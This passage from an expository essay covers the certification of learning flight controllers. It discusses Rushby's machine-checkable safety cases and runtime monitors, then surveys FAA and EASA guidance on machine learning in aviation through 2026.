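A long safety case can look plausible and still contain a mistake that no reader notices. In a 2009 paper, Rushby proposed expressing the argument in a form that a computer can analyse, and illustrated this with a self-checking pair, two computers that do the same work and compare answers. One of the techniques, k-induction, proves that a property always holds by showing that it holds for the first few steps and that any run of that many good steps leads to another good one.

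He also wanted to generate monitors from the analysed safety case and use them to decide when the aircraft should enter its adaptive mode. Such a monitor might be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no faults at all. Suppose that a learner issues a dangerous command once in 100,000 hours, and that engineers are 99.9 per cent sure that its monitor is perfect. Even if a faulty monitor never worked, the combined rate would be

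10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per hour.

This failure rate is a thousand times lower than the learner's alone, but still ten times the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure. The engineers would justify the second number by proof, so they would not need to insert thousands of faults. But the proof can show only that the monitor enforces the safety case, so even a perfect monitor will not cover a kind of damage that the safety case leaves out.

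### The rules in 2026

The FAA's roadmap is a plan, not a regulation, so manufacturers cannot certify a product just by following it. In the roadmap, the FAA expects developers to finish the safety work on a frozen system before use, and leaves online learning, where the system keeps changing, to research.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published more detailed guidance in March 2024, in the second version of its concept paper on machine learning. EASA described the paper as a set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. Manufacturers can use it to prepare an application until binding rules exist. The paper covers systems that assist people and systems that work with people under their full oversight. EASA expected to address systems with full authority later.

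EASA's main new idea is "learning assurance", which requires developers to show that the training data were correct and representative, that the training worked, and that the trained network performs well on cases it has not seen. EASA treats training and operation as separate phases, and in operation the network calculates outputs from new data. The method therefore fits a frozen network, and a further argument would be needed for a network that keeps training during the flight.

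EASA's limits apply even to frozen networks. The agency grades components by how much harm their failure could do, from A for the most critical to D for much less critical ones. It will initially accept no level A or B components that use supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples with known answers, and will accept unsupervised learning, which has no such answers, only at level D. EASA set these limits because it has little operational experience with the guidance and does not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. A network with full authority over an airliner's control surfaces would normally fall into the excluded levels, whether or not it learned in flight.

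EASA started to turn this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published the proposal NPA 2025-07. EASA says the proposal responds to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires aviation rules to take account of the Act's demands on high-risk systems. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers the same two levels, assistance and teamwork, with supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each field of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal, so it was not yet binding.

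The conference paper also shows why unforeseen damage fits badly into this framework. EASA wants evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain", meaning the conditions its developers say it can handle. Developers can declare a range of speeds, heights and sensor faults, but not a condition they haven't thought of. EASA also asks for evidence from abnormal conditions and rare cases, but someone has to choose those too.

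In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and extends the guidance to systems that operate with a person watching remotely or with nobody present. Neither addition approves online learning. A developer can train an agent by reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze it before delivery, as the X-62A's engineers did before each flight.

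The draft may include a change that matters to the adaptation argument. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post, EASA proposes a credit for "net safety benefit", which would let developers work to an assurance level one step lower if their system clearly makes flying safer overall. Certification has traditionally considered only the harm that a system might do, so a controller that saves damaged aircraft earned no credit for doing so. By the same account, however, EASA would not allow the reduction for the most catastrophic failures, so a learning controller that could crash a healthy airliner would not qualify.

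The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint standard on machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. Their working group planned to limit the first edition to networks that finish training before use. EASA said in 2024 that it would use this work to fill gaps in its own guidance. Such a standard has no legal force until a regulator accepts it as a way to comply, as the FAA did with DO-178B.

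Jacklin's statement that the FAA had certified no learning flight controller was true in 2008 and is probably still true, though the evidence is indirect. In 2024 the FAA was still treating in-flight learning as a research problem, which would be odd if it had already approved such a controller. The statement did not cover gain scheduling, which the FAA has long accepted, or military products such as the adaptive guided bomb. Without an earlier approval to cite, a first applicant would still have to agree with the regulator on what counts as enough evidence.
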